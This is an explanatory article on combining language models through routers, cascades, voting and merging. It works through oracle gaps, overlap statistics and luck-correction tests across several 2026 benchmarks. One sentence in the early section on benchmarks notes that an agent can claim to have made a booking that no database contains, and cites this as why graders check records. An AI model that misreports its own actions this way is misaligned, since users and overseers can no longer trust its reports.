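# Combining several AI models to solve tasks that no single model solves: measurement, routing and agent design

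## What it means to combine models, with a small example

Combining AI models means building one system that can call on several models, in the hope that it completes more tasks than the best of them completes alone. This is plausible because leading models with similar overall scores often succeed on different tasks. Whether the system does complete more tasks depends on how it chooses among the models or among their answers.

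### Models, tasks and runs

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A workflow agent is a model in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as looking up an order or changing a customer record, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop continues until the job is done. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic calls this surrounding software the agent harness and notes that a test of an agent always tests the harness and model together. A fair comparison of two models therefore uses the same harness for both.

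A benchmark is a collection of tasks, each with defined inputs and a fixed standard of success. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent handles a frustrated customer who wants a refund. It must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. A grader then checks the records to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, because an agent can say, for example, that it made a booking when no database contains one. A run is one attempt at a task, and a model's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves with one run per task.

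The same model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, most obviously because it draws each token at random. Users can set the temperature to 0 so that the model always takes the most probable token, yet answers still vary. Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the remaining variation to how servers group requests into batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. This affects agents more than chatbots, since a bad lookup at step three becomes the input to step four.

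Two measures describe this variation: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model completes the refund task in 75% of its runs, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k matters to a programmer who can throw away failed attempts, while a company whose customers each get one attempt needs consistency and so cares about pass^k.

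Measuring pass@3 and pass^3 requires repeated runs of each task, because the same single-run pass rate can go with different values of both. A model that passes 60% of a benchmark may solve the same 60% of tasks every time, in which case pass@3 and pass^3 are both 60%. Or it may have a 60% chance of solving each task, in which case pass@3 is 94% and pass^3 is 22%.

### Three models and 200 tasks

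Suppose a company tests models A, B and C on 200 workflow tasks, running each model once on each task. The three models are the pool, which is the set of models a system can call on. The numbers below are invented.

| Models that solve the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60 |
| A and B only | 25 |
| A and C only | 10 |
| B and C only | 5 |
| A only | 25 |
| B only | 20 |
| C only | 15 |
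| None | 40 |
| Total | 200 |

Model A solves 60 + 25 + 10 + 25 = 120 tasks, a pass rate of 60%. Model B solves 110 (55%) and model C solves 90 (45%). A ranking by pass rate shows only that A comes first, B second and C third.

In the table, at least one model solves 160 of the 200 tasks, so the pool's union coverage is 80%. All three models fail the other 40 tasks, so the all-wrong rate, written β, is 20%. The oracle is an imaginary chooser that always picks a model that will succeed, if there is one. Nobody can build it, but it marks the upper limit for any system that picks one model's answer. The oracle passes 80% of the tasks and A passes 60%, so the oracle gap is 20 percentage points, or 40 tasks that A fails and another model solves. Only B solves 20 of these, only C solves 15, and both solve the remaining 5.

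Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, expresses the same gap as the failure rate of the best single model minus β, which here is 40% − 20% = 20 points. β alone does not determine the gap. If A had solved 155 of the 160 solvable tasks, β would still be 20%, but the gap would be only 2.5 points, which would hardly justify paying for a second model.

The choice of model matters only on the 100 disagreement tasks, because all three models solve 60 of the other tasks and none solves the remaining 40. A solves 60 of the disagreement tasks, B solves 50 and C solves 30. Picking a model at random for each task would solve about 47 on average, which is worse than always using A. So a system that chooses between models needs some information about their strengths just to match A.

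The Jaccard overlap is a common measure of how alike two models are. It is the number of tasks both models solve divided by the number at least one solves. For A and B it is 85/145, or 59%. For A and C it is 50%, and for B and C 48%. Low overlap is not a goal in itself. B and C have the lowest overlap of the three pairs, but together they solve the fewest tasks, 135 compared with 145 for A and B.

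Comparing 160 with A's 120 is not quite fair, because the 160 comes from three runs per task and the 120 from one. Some of the 40 tasks that A failed and B or C passed may be ones A would have passed on a second try. A heterogeneous ensemble, a system that uses a pool of different models, therefore has to beat repeated runs of A as well as a single run. The table also omits the cost of each run and how often a wrong result is accepted as correct.

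### Four ways to combine them

*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by whether they combine models before, during or after the answer is written. Methods that combine models during writing merge short stretches of text and feed each merged stretch back to all the models. Someone who buys models as finished services mostly works with whole answers, for which there are four options.

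- Route before answering: a router reads the task and picks the model to run. The other models never start, which saves money, but the router has only the task to go on.
- Escalate after a failed check: in a cascade, one model runs first and a verifier (a test, a program or another model that judges finished work) checks the result. If the check fails, the next model tries.
- Run several and pick: every model attempts the task, and a verifier or a vote selects one of the answers. The system pays for all the runs, and in return it compares actual results.
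- Run several and merge: a further model reads all the answers and writes a new one from them. A design called Mixture-of-Agents repeats this over several rounds.

Model A solves 120 of the 200 tasks, B solves 25 of the 80 that A fails, and C solves 15 of the remaining 55, so at least one model solves 160 tasks in total. A perfect router would solve all 160. So would a cascade or a run of all three models, if a flawless verifier checked the answers. None of these methods can go higher, because each returns an answer that one of the models produced. More generally, Chen states that no router, vote or cascade can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of tasks that every model fails.

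Merging can in principle avoid that limit, since a new answer can combine the sound parts of several faulty ones. But it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. It is also unclear whether the merged answers should come from different models. *When to Ensemble* (2025) cites Self-MoA, which merges several answers from the single best model and sometimes does better than a mixture of models.

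Voting needs no verifier, but it does poorly in the example. At least two models are right on only 100 tasks, so a strict majority vote solves 20 fewer than A does alone. If the system follows A whenever all three answers differ, it solves at most 125. The classical case for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles* (Kuncheva and Rodríguez, 2012) restates it for machine learning. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as voters are added. The example meets neither condition. Model C is right only 45% of the time, and the models' errors are not independent. Independent models with these pass rates would all fail on 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 10%, of the tasks. In the table they all fail on 20%, as one would expect if some tasks are hard for every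 model.

### Where the idea comes from

Rice posed this problem for algorithms in general, long before language models, in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975). *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012), a survey, treats the 1976 publication of his work as the original description. Given a set of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance, the task is to find the rule that assigns each problem to the algorithm that does best on it. Later researchers compared such rules with the best single algorithm and the oracle, which *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) calls the "single-best solver" and the "virtual best solver". Research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, used the same two reference points. In *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion*, Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin (2001) counted their "oracle" as correct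 whenever at least one classifier was correct, and compared it with some two dozen real combination rules. On satellite images, with the largest training set, the best classifier reached 80.6%, the oracle 90.5% and the best rule 84.6%. On speech sounds the figures were 75.2%, 97.6% and 78.0%, so the oracle gap was much larger but the best rule gained less. Kuncheva and colleagues suspected that the classifiers depended too much on one another. The speech task also had only two possible answers, so whenever any of its ten classifiers disagreed, at least one had to be right and the oracle was counted as correct. A large oracle gap on a multiple-choice test may be inflated in the same way.

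The first combined systems for language models used models that are now long out of date. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a cascade in which a small trained model scored the reliability of each answer from 0 to 1. To classify headlines about the gold price, the system sent each one to the cheap model GPT-J first and accepted any answer that scored above 0.96. It sent the remaining headlines to a second model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 only for those that were still unresolved. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could be more accurate because a given cheap model could be right where GPT-4 was wrong, on about 6% of the headlines. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) published 405,467 recorded results from 11 models in *ROUTERBENCH*, so that others could test routers without paying for new runs. Their oracle came close to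 perfect at low cost, but their simple trained routers did not clearly beat a baseline that mixed models at random in the best proportions for a given budget. The routers did better on questions from a search company, where a word like "2024" showed that a question needed a model with web access. In simulation, cascades beat every individual model by a wide margin when the verifier erred on up to 10% of answers, but deteriorated quickly once it erred on more than 20%.

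### The decision

The company with the 200 tasks can run everything on A and expect roughly 120 successes, or it can add B, C or both and choose a way to combine them. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports large oracle gaps on many of 16 benchmarks. Most of the team works at Martian, a company that builds routers. Chen tried four routers on a pool of 15 current models and recovered almost none of the gap. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns how much a perfect choice of model for each task could gain, and the second concerns how much of that gain actual routers achieved. The company's decision depends largely on whether it can check finished work easily. If it can check that a refund appears in the ledger with the right amount, for example, a cascade from A to B is a serious option. Without such a check, it has to trust a router's guess,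 a vote or a merged answer, and A alone may well be the better choice.

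## Counting which tasks each model solves

To produce a table like the one for models A, B and C, a company runs every candidate model on the same tasks, with the same harness, tools and grader. It records each pass or fail in a grid with a row for each task and a column for each model.

### From the grid to a coverage curve

Jaccard overlap can mislead, because it is low whenever one model is much weaker than the other, even if the weaker one adds nothing. A model that solved only 30 of the 200 tasks, all of them among A's 120, would have a Jaccard overlap of 25% with A but be useless as its partner. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) avoids this problem by measuring nesting, which is the share of the weaker model's successes that the stronger model also achieves. Nesting is 100% for the useless partner. For B it is 77%, because A solves 85 of the 110 tasks that B solves.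 If B's successes were scattered at random, nesting would still be about 60%, because A solves 60% of all the tasks.

The next step is to count the tasks that exactly one model solves. In the example there are 60, and A solves 25 of them. If the company drops A from the pool, union coverage falls by those 25 tasks, from 160 to 135.

A greedy coverage curve shows how quickly extra models stop helping. It starts with the best model and at each step adds the one that solves the most tasks still unsolved. In the example, one model solves 120 tasks, two solve 145 and three solve 160. The greedy order can miss the best group of a given size, because the best pair may not include the best single model. But a pool of eight models has only 28 pairs and 56 triples, so a short program can check them all.

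### KWBench

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) made these counts in April 2026 for 223 tasks from professional work, such as assessing acquisition offers, negotiating contracts and analysing fraud. The tasks test whether a model recognises, without a hint, what kind of problem it faces. In one, the model has to draft a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven out three colleagues. The file also shows that he once sued an employer for wrongful termination and that he alone looks after three critical systems. Because the plan may end up as evidence in a lawsuit, it should set goals that he can reach without anyone's cooperation, and there should be no doubt about whether he met them. Every frontier model wrote a conventional plan with collaborative, subjective goals and scored zero.

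Each task has 15 yes-or-no criteria: five mandatory, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". An answer passes the task if it meets all five mandatory criteria, and scores 0 otherwise. A passing answer scores 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets. Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge and graded each criterion separately.

Maloo ran 16 models from 10 organisations three times each and kept the run with the highest overall score for each model. A task counts as solved by a model only if the model solved it in that run. A model's best and worst runs typically differed by one to three percentage points.

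Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 61 passes, or 27.9% of the 219 tasks on which it produced a usable result. GPT-5.4 came second with 47, or 21.1%. Both models passed 26 tasks, Opus alone passed 35 and GPT-5.4 alone passed 21, so their Jaccard overlap is 26/82, or 31.7%. Among the eight models covered by most of the further analysis, the average pairwise overlap is 29.3%, and no pair exceeds 45%.

Maloo's web page on the results, KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks*, gives the full greedy order for these eight:

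| Model added | Tasks it passes | New tasks | Running total | Share of all 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 21 | 82 | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 13 | 95 | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 8 | 103 | 46.2% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 45 | 4 | 107 | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 33 | 2 | 109 | 48.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 31 | 2 | 111 | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 2 | 113 | 50.7% |

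A model's score poorly predicts how many new tasks it adds to a group. GLM-5 Turbo passes 45 tasks, almost as many as GPT-5.4, but the models added before it already cover 41 of them. Of the 113 tasks that the eight models cover together, 44 are passed by only one model: 14 by Opus, 10 by GPT-5.4, 7 by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 13 by the other five combined. Only two tasks are passed by all eight. The other eight of the 16 models add only three more tasks.

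Maloo also looked at what kinds of task separate the two leaders. The 35 tasks that Opus passes and GPT-5.4 fails tend to involve hidden incentives and patterns buried in raw data, while the 21 that GPT-5.4 passes and Opus fails tend to involve strategy and office politics. A router could use this difference if it held on new tasks, but the evidence is thin because the largest groups that Maloo names contain five and six tasks.

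### How much overlap chance would produce

Maloo compares the 31.7% Jaccard overlap only with the 77% (47/61) that would have resulted if Opus had passed everything GPT-5.4 passed, and the actual figure is far lower. The overlap could also be compared with what independence would produce. If the two models' passes were independent, Opus would pass the same share of GPT-5.4's 47 tasks as of all 223, or about 13 tasks (61 × 47/223).

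| | Tasks both pass | Jaccard overlap | Tasks GPT-5.4 adds to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent passes | 13 | 13.5% | 34 |
| Observed | 26 | 31.7% | 21 |
| Full nesting | 47 | 77% | 0 |

The two models have twice as many solved tasks in common as they would if their successes were independent, and a little over half as many as they would if the stronger model solved every task the weaker one did. This partial overlap is a weaker finding than the "fundamentally disjoint" profiles that Maloo describes.

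The same calculation for all eight models gives a combined total of about 176 tasks if their results were independent and 61 if they were nested. Together they passed 113. Independence would also leave about 81 tasks with exactly one solver, but KWBench had 44. Those 44 tasks are therefore no sign of unusual specialisation, because many tasks will have a single solver when every model passes only a small share of them.

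Random failures reduce the overlap between the tasks that the leading models pass, pushing it towards the 13.5% expected if they passed tasks independently. Low overlap could therefore also be due to run-to-run luck. On the KWBench page, Maloo argues the opposite, that a noisy gate would have increased the overlap.

The gate also makes the counts sensitive to single verdicts. Opus failed exactly one mandatory criterion on 55 tasks, nearly as many as it passed, and GPT-5.4 did so on 77, compared with 47 passes. One different ruling by the judge would turn any of these failures into a pass. Maloo tried Opus as the judge and found it too harsh, which suggests that another judge would have produced a different grid. Maloo lists the reliance on a single judge as a limitation of the study.

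### From coverage to a recommendation

Maloo concludes that relying on a single frontier model is "structurally inadequate" for workflow agents that must work across many fields. Maloo cites an increase in coverage from 54% to 100% of the solvable tasks when tasks are routed across an ensemble.

The 113 tasks are those the oracle would pass; Maloo did not run a router. The pool covers 100% of solvable tasks by construction, because a task counts as solvable when at least one of the eight models passes it. Opus's 54% share also depends on the pool. If passes by any of the 16 models count instead, the solvable set grows to 116 tasks and Opus's share falls to 53%.

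The oracle gap is 52 of the 223 tasks, or 23 percentage points. A company that found a gap this large in its own work would have good reason to look further. But even the oracle would fail 110 tasks, almost half of the benchmark. If a 27% success rate is inadequate for an autonomous agent, the oracle's 51% surely is too. The tasks it would fail include every one in the mechanism design category, where a system of rules or incentives rewards the wrong behaviour.

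This gap may also be unusually hard to close. KWBench tests whether a model recognises what kind of problem it has, and a router that assigned tasks by kind of problem would need the same ability. Checking the finished answers is no easier, because, as Maloo stresses, an analysis of the wrong problem reads as competent work. The judge could detect the mistake only because its criteria described the traps. Although the conclusion is about workflow agents, KWBench mostly grades written advice and documents. Unlike AutomationBench, it does not test whether an agent can change records correctly in other software.

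The size of the gap also depends partly on the difficulty of the tasks and on all-or-nothing scoring. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers 615 business questions and gives partial credit. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which are from about the same generation as KWBench's models. Sonnet has the highest average, 88.4%, and an oracle that picked the best of the three answers to every question would average 92.8%. That is a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 23 on KWBench. The two results are much closer when measured against the room for improvement. Sonnet leaves only 11.6 points to gain, and the oracle would gain 39% of them, while on KWBench the oracle passes 32% of the tasks that Opus fails.

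### Newer models, compared by benchmark and by type of task

Models have improved a great deal since April 2026, and the better the best model is, the less the others can add. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares six models on fourteen benchmarks, using the tables that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 in July. It expresses each score as a percentage of the top score on that benchmark. The best single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averages 97.6%. An oracle that picks the best model for each benchmark averages 100% by definition. Choosing between Sol and Claude Fable 5 is enough to reach 100%, because one or the other has the top score on every benchmark.

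Kaliaperumal's oracle chooses one model per benchmark, so its gain of 2.4 points isn't directly comparable to the 23 points from KWBench's oracle, which chooses differently. If two models each solved a different half of a benchmark's tasks, Kaliaperumal's oracle would gain nothing from having both, while an oracle that chose a model for each task would double its score. Perfect choice could therefore add at least 2.4 points on these benchmarks. Kaliaperumal also points out that the oracle knows which benchmark each task belongs to, while a router in production has to infer the type of task.

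Many companies know what each workflow is for, so they can often choose a model for it without a router. Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding in large repositories, and Sol scores 64.6%, so a company that wants only a coding agent can choose Fable 5 on that basis. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on enterprise data workflows, also reports differences by domain among the models of autumn 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads overall and in three of the five domains, GPT-6 Astra leads in forecasting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads in compliance.

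A benchmark with few questions of each type gives only weak evidence about which model is better at which type. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 235 questions that students had chosen because they were easy for people but the chatbots of October 2025 got them wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level on text questions, at 84.0% and 83.3%, but Gemini led by 66.9% to 58.7% on questions that include a picture. No model came first on every type of task, and weaker models did well on some. Kimi K2.5, for example, got 83% on arithmetic reasoning. But one of the narrower types has only six questions, and even Gemini's lead on picture questions is uncertain, because there are only 43 of them and the standard error of each score is more than six points.

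Santelmo and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Flash as their grader, but unlike Maloo, they checked it against people. It agreed with them on 96.6% of text answers. This is only weak evidence that the grader is reliable on KWBench, because Santelmo and colleagues' questions have definite answers, while on KWBench the judge has to decide whether an essay contains a certain line of reasoning.

### Overlap counts from autumn 2026

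Several newer studies count successes task by task, and the strongest evidence against pooling comes from mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, proved 281, and all nine models together proved 282. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs, the stronger model proved at least 95% of the theorems that the weaker one proved.

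The pattern also holds without Astra. Astra is the only solver of 66 tasks, so the other eight models solve 216 between them, and the best of these, Claude Opus 5, solves 211 alone. Arnal and colleagues found that the models differed in their ability to build the definitions and intermediate results that a proof needs, with little sign that they specialise by field of mathematics. The set-up may also have favoured nesting. Each model could test its proof with the checker and keep revising until it had spent $200 on the task, so it could often repair a small mistake that would have made a single attempt fail.

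The gain from combining models varies across tasks that involve acting in a physical or simulated world. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 157 planning tasks, such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. Astra completed 126. Adding Gemini 4 Argon brings the total to 137, and the other eight models add only five more. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a test of robot control with 84 tasks, Astra solves 16 and Opus 5.5 solves 13, including 8 that both solve. If their successes were independent, the expected overlap would be between two and three tasks. Together they solve 21, and three further models add none. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well 20 models can simulate an environment in text. Astra scores 49.6% alone and 54.4% combined with Opus 5.5, while all 20 models together score 61.3%.

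The evidence that models really do solve different tasks is strongest where the leading models have similar overall scores. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran models 16 times on each of 84 game-building tasks and counted a task as solved when a model passed most of its attempts. The top five models, all released before the autumn, each solved between 41 and 44 tasks. Together they solved 58, but only 27 were solved by all five, a wider spread than chance would produce. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares seven newer models on engineering tasks in unfamiliar code. The scores of the top two, Opus 5.5 and Astra, have a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks. They differ by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

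In *DeltaScience* (2026), a set of 65 scientific problems, choosing the best of 11 systems for each problem would give an average score 8.4 points higher than the top single system's. Older coding agents show a gap of similar size. Liu and colleagues analysed entries submitted from 2023 to 2025 to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The two leading entries each solve 396 issues and together solve 414, while the top ten together solve 449. Median nesting among the 16 strongest entries is 93.5%, compared with 77.4% if successes were scattered at random. Combining ten entries can therefore give a noticeable gain even when they are strongly nested.

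The table compares the results that can be put on one scale. Its last column divides the oracle gap by the best model's failure rate, because a strong model leaves less to gain from adding others.

| Study and tasks | Models in the pool | Best single model | Union coverage | Oracle gap (points) | Share of the best model's failures that another model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maloo, professional judgement | 8 | 27.4% | 50.7% | 23.3 | 32% |
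| Turkel and colleagues, game building | 5 | 52.4% | 69.0% | 16.7 | 35% |
| *GlobeBench*, simulated environments | 20 | 49.6% | 61.3% | 11.8 | 23% |
| Liu and colleagues, software issues | 10 | 79.2% | 89.8% | 10.6 | 51% |
| Huang and colleagues, planning | 10 | 80.3% | 90.4% | 10.2 | 52% |
| *RobotWorld*, robot control | 5 | 19.0% | 25.0% | 6.0 | 7% |
| Arnal and colleagues, formal proofs | 9 | 82.4% | 82.7% | 0.3 | 2% |

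The pools differ in size, and union coverage can only rise as a pool grows, so small differences between rows mean little, but some differences are large. Astra has almost the same pass rate on planning as on formal proofs, but other models solve half of the tasks it fails in planning and almost none of those it fails in proofs. A company therefore cannot infer its own oracle gap from the best model's pass rate and has to count which of its own tasks each model solves.

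The count also needs repeating when a much stronger model appears. In *GlobeBench*, Astra alone covers slightly more of the items than the other 19 models together, which cover 49.1%. On the formal proofs, choosing perfectly among the eight other models would have raised the total from 211 to 216, while switching to Astra raises it to 281.

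## Checking that the differences are not luck

The grid for models A, B and C holds one run per model and task, so some of its entries are due to luck. Suppose A can do a certain task half the time. If A happens to fail and B happens to pass, the oracle solves one more task than A, although A might well pass on the next run. If A passes and B fails, the oracle loses nothing, because it picks A. Good and bad luck therefore do not cancel, and the oracle scores too high on average because it takes the best of several noisy results. This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions. When bidders estimate the value of an oil field with some error, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most.

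### Two runs of one model can look like two models

Suppose a single model runs twice on 200 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each. Both runs solve about 50 of the tasks, each solves about another 50 that the other fails, and both fail on the remaining 50 or so. If someone recorded the two runs as two models, the pool would have a union coverage of about 75% and an oracle gap of about 25 points, more than the 20 points for A, B and C. The Jaccard overlap would be about 50/150, or 33%.

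If a model has a chance p of solving each task, two independent runs are expected to both solve a share p² of the tasks, and at least one run is expected to solve 2p − p². The expected Jaccard overlap is the first share divided by the second, or p/(2 − p). It is 60% for a model that succeeds 75% of the time and 82% for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

Maloo found a Jaccard overlap of 31.7% between the two leading models on KWBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their pass rates are well below 50%, but the calculation can still apply because tasks that no run could pass do not affect the overlap. A model with a 50% chance on 122 of the 223 tasks and no chance on the rest would pass about 61 tasks per run, as Opus did. Two of its runs would have about 30 passes in common and pass about 91 different tasks in total. Opus and GPT-5.4 had 26 in common and passed 82 in total. Luck alone could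 therefore produce an overlap as low as theirs, although nothing shows that it did.

A model's total score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks change, because lucky passes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. Maloo's finding that a model's best and worst runs typically differ by only one to three percentage points therefore does not show that the runs pass the same tasks. Any two runs of the imaginary model would disagree on about 61 tasks, yet the best and worst of three runs would differ by only about four points on average. For a much steadier model with the same pass rate, whose runs had an overlap of 80%, the difference would still be about two points. Three runs are too few to tell these two models apart by their total scores.

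The comparison between Opus and GPT-5.4 lacks a control that compares two runs of the same model. Maloo ran every model three times, so this only requires calculating the overlap between two Opus runs. If that overlap were 85%, most of the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 would be real, but if it were 35%, GPT-5.4 would add little beyond what a second run of Opus would add.

### Giving the best model as many tries

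To rule out luck, a company has to run each model several times on each task and record a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. A small number of runs still leaves a lot of doubt. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) point out in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* that a model that fails a task in all 16 runs could still have a success rate of up to 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

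The repeated runs also allow a fair comparison between the pool, which solved 160 tasks, and three runs of A. Three runs would solve 120 tasks if A always repeats its first result, and about 187 if A has a 60% chance of solving each task in each run. The one-run grid can't distinguish between these two cases.

Teng-Ruei Chen (not the Chen who derived the 1 − β limit) proves a related result in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?* (2026, since revised and retitled). On any given task, several independent runs of the model most likely to solve it are at least as likely to include a success as the same number of runs, each by a different model. A mixed pool can still beat repeated runs of A, because A is not the best model on every task and the company does not know in advance on which tasks another model is better.

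Trying a model several times and keeping the best result can raise scores as much as choosing the best model for each task. *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and settings from seven families of open video generators, scoring each clip with an automatic measure fitted to human preferences. Scores for clips made with the same prompt, model and settings had a standard deviation of 0.42. Choosing the best combination for each prompt in hindsight raised the score by 0.38 over always using the combination that was best overall. Making four clips and letting an automatic judge choose one raised it by 0.35 to 0.52, depending on the generator. Four clips from a small model cost $0.296 and the chosen clip scored 0.001 on average, while one clip from the largest model cost $0.298 and scored −0.105.

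### Choosing on some runs and scoring on others

The winner's curse arises because the oracle uses the same runs to choose a model and to score it. A split-half test separates these steps by dividing each model's runs on each task into two halves. The first half is used to choose a model for each task and the best single model overall, and the second half is used to score both choices. Averaging the results over many random splits makes the estimate more stable.

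The test removes the false gap between the two runs of the 50% model. For each task, it picks whichever copy happened to pass in the first round. That copy still has only a 50% chance of passing in the second round, so picking it gives no advantage.

A company that has only one run per model can do a small version of this test with 80 more runs. It needs to rerun only the 40 of the 200 tasks that A failed and another model solved, once with A and once with a model that solved the task. On the other 160 tasks, the oracle keeps A because either A passed or every model failed. If B and C now solve 28 of the 40 tasks and A solves 12, the estimated gain is 16 tasks, or 8 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the original grid. Such estimates tend to be somewhat low, because a choice based on few runs is sometimes wrong even when one model really is better.

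Wang applied the same idea to 150 prompts and four of the video set-ups. The oracle gap was 0.426 when Wang used the same clips to choose between set-ups and to score them. It was 0.199 when Wang chose on one set of clips and scored on another, so 47% of the gap was reproducible. In a second calculation, Wang attributed 63% of the prompt-to-prompt variance in the differences between set-ups to stable effects and the rest to chance.

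A difference can also look reproducible when it is not if the tests share a random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. Image and video generators start from random noise, so clips made with the same seed start from the same noise. Wang trained a router on clips that all had the same seed and tested it on new prompts. The router gained 0.224 when the test clips also used that seed, but only 0.155 when each prompt had its own. It had partly learned which set-ups did well with that starting noise. Testers who fix a seed to make their results repeatable should therefore use different seeds for the final score.

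### Re-dealing the results

Cakiroglu and colleagues propose a test that needs no new runs if the company already has several per model and task. It asks how large an oracle gap would appear if all the models were equally good at each task:

1. Calculate the oracle gap from the recorded results.
2. For each task, put the passes and failures of all the models into one pile.
3. Shuffle the pile and deal it back in equal hands, one for each model.
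4. Calculate the gap again, and repeat the shuffle a few thousand times.

If the real gap is no larger than most of the gaps from shuffled results, luck is enough to explain it. For example, five models might each attempt a problem 16 times and succeed 10 times in total. If one model has four of those successes, twice the average, it might look like a specialist. But if the 10 successes fell at random among the 80 attempts, at least one model would have four or more about half the time.

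Cakiroglu and colleagues applied the test to five versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, trained identically except for the random seed. They counted a version as solving one of the 240 geometry problems if it succeeded in at least 10% of its runs, which means at least two of 16. The oracle gap was 11.3 percentage points. The shuffled results had an average gap of 9.6 points, and about 7% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the real one. In the split-half test, the gap was only 2.0 points. When the team collected 64 new runs of each version on each problem, the gap shrank to 5.8 points, and shuffling reproduced 4.7 points of it.

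Luck may account for less of the original gap than the 85% (0.096/0.113) these figures suggest. In simulations with a true gap of about five points, the test detected the gap only half the time with 16 runs, but 90% of the time with 64. Subtracting the shuffled average from the observed gap also underestimates real differences. In simulations with true gaps of at least two points, the remainder was only 14% to 35% of the true gap. This is partly because the oracle already gets credit, through luck, for many of the problems on which a specialist would really help, and partly because shuffling spreads the specialist's successes among the other hands, which enlarges the shuffled gap.

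The plain shuffle also works poorly when some models are better than others overall, because it moves strong models' successes to weak ones. Cakiroglu and colleagues combined the five versions with five versions of a smaller, weaker model. The oracle gap was 0.150 and the shuffled average was 0.148, so the test could not distinguish the real gap from luck. They then designed a second test that also keeps each model's total fixed. Whenever it moves a success from one model to another on one task, it moves a success the opposite way on another task. The average gap in this test was 0.103, and fewer than one in a thousand of the randomised grids had a gap as large as the real one.

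A company whose models have pass rates of 60%, 55% and 45% should use this second test. It assumes that one model's advantage over another is the same on every task when measured in log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the chance of success. If the advantage is constant on some other scale, the test can detect specialisation that is not there. In one such simulation, which used a stricter threshold for counting a problem as solved, this happened 33% of the time.

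Differences in training can produce real specialists. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained one version of the seven-billion-parameter model on geometry problems and another on MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures. After light training, the oracle gap was 0.045 and the shuffled average was 0.041. After training three times as long on more problems, the gap was 0.054 and the shuffled average was 0.032, and none of 2,000 shuffles matched the real gap. Each version was now better at its own subject. The geometry version solved 45.2% of geometry problems and the MathVista version solved 38.8%. On MathVista, the geometry version solved 64.4% and the MathVista version solved 67.8%. Commercial models from different companies differ in data, design and training, so they probably resemble these specialists more than they resemble five seeds of one model, but Cakiroglu and colleagues did not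 test a pool of commercial models.

### How much a perfect router could gain

Even with unlimited data, an oracle would outperform a perfect router. Suppose ten models each have an independent 10% chance of solving a task. An oracle that sees the results succeeds whenever at least one model does, which is 65% of the time. A router has to choose before any model runs, so the best it can do is pick the model with the highest success rate on that task, which here is 10%. The remaining 55 points are luck that no router can predict, although a company could gain them by running all ten models and checking the answers.

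Teng-Ruei Chen measured both limits with 30 runs each of 11 small open models, at a low temperature. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best single model averages 82.6%. A perfect router would reach 87.7%, and one run of each of the 11 models would include a correct answer for 91.3% of the problems. The difference between the last two figures is 3.5 points on MATH-500, 0.4 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions).

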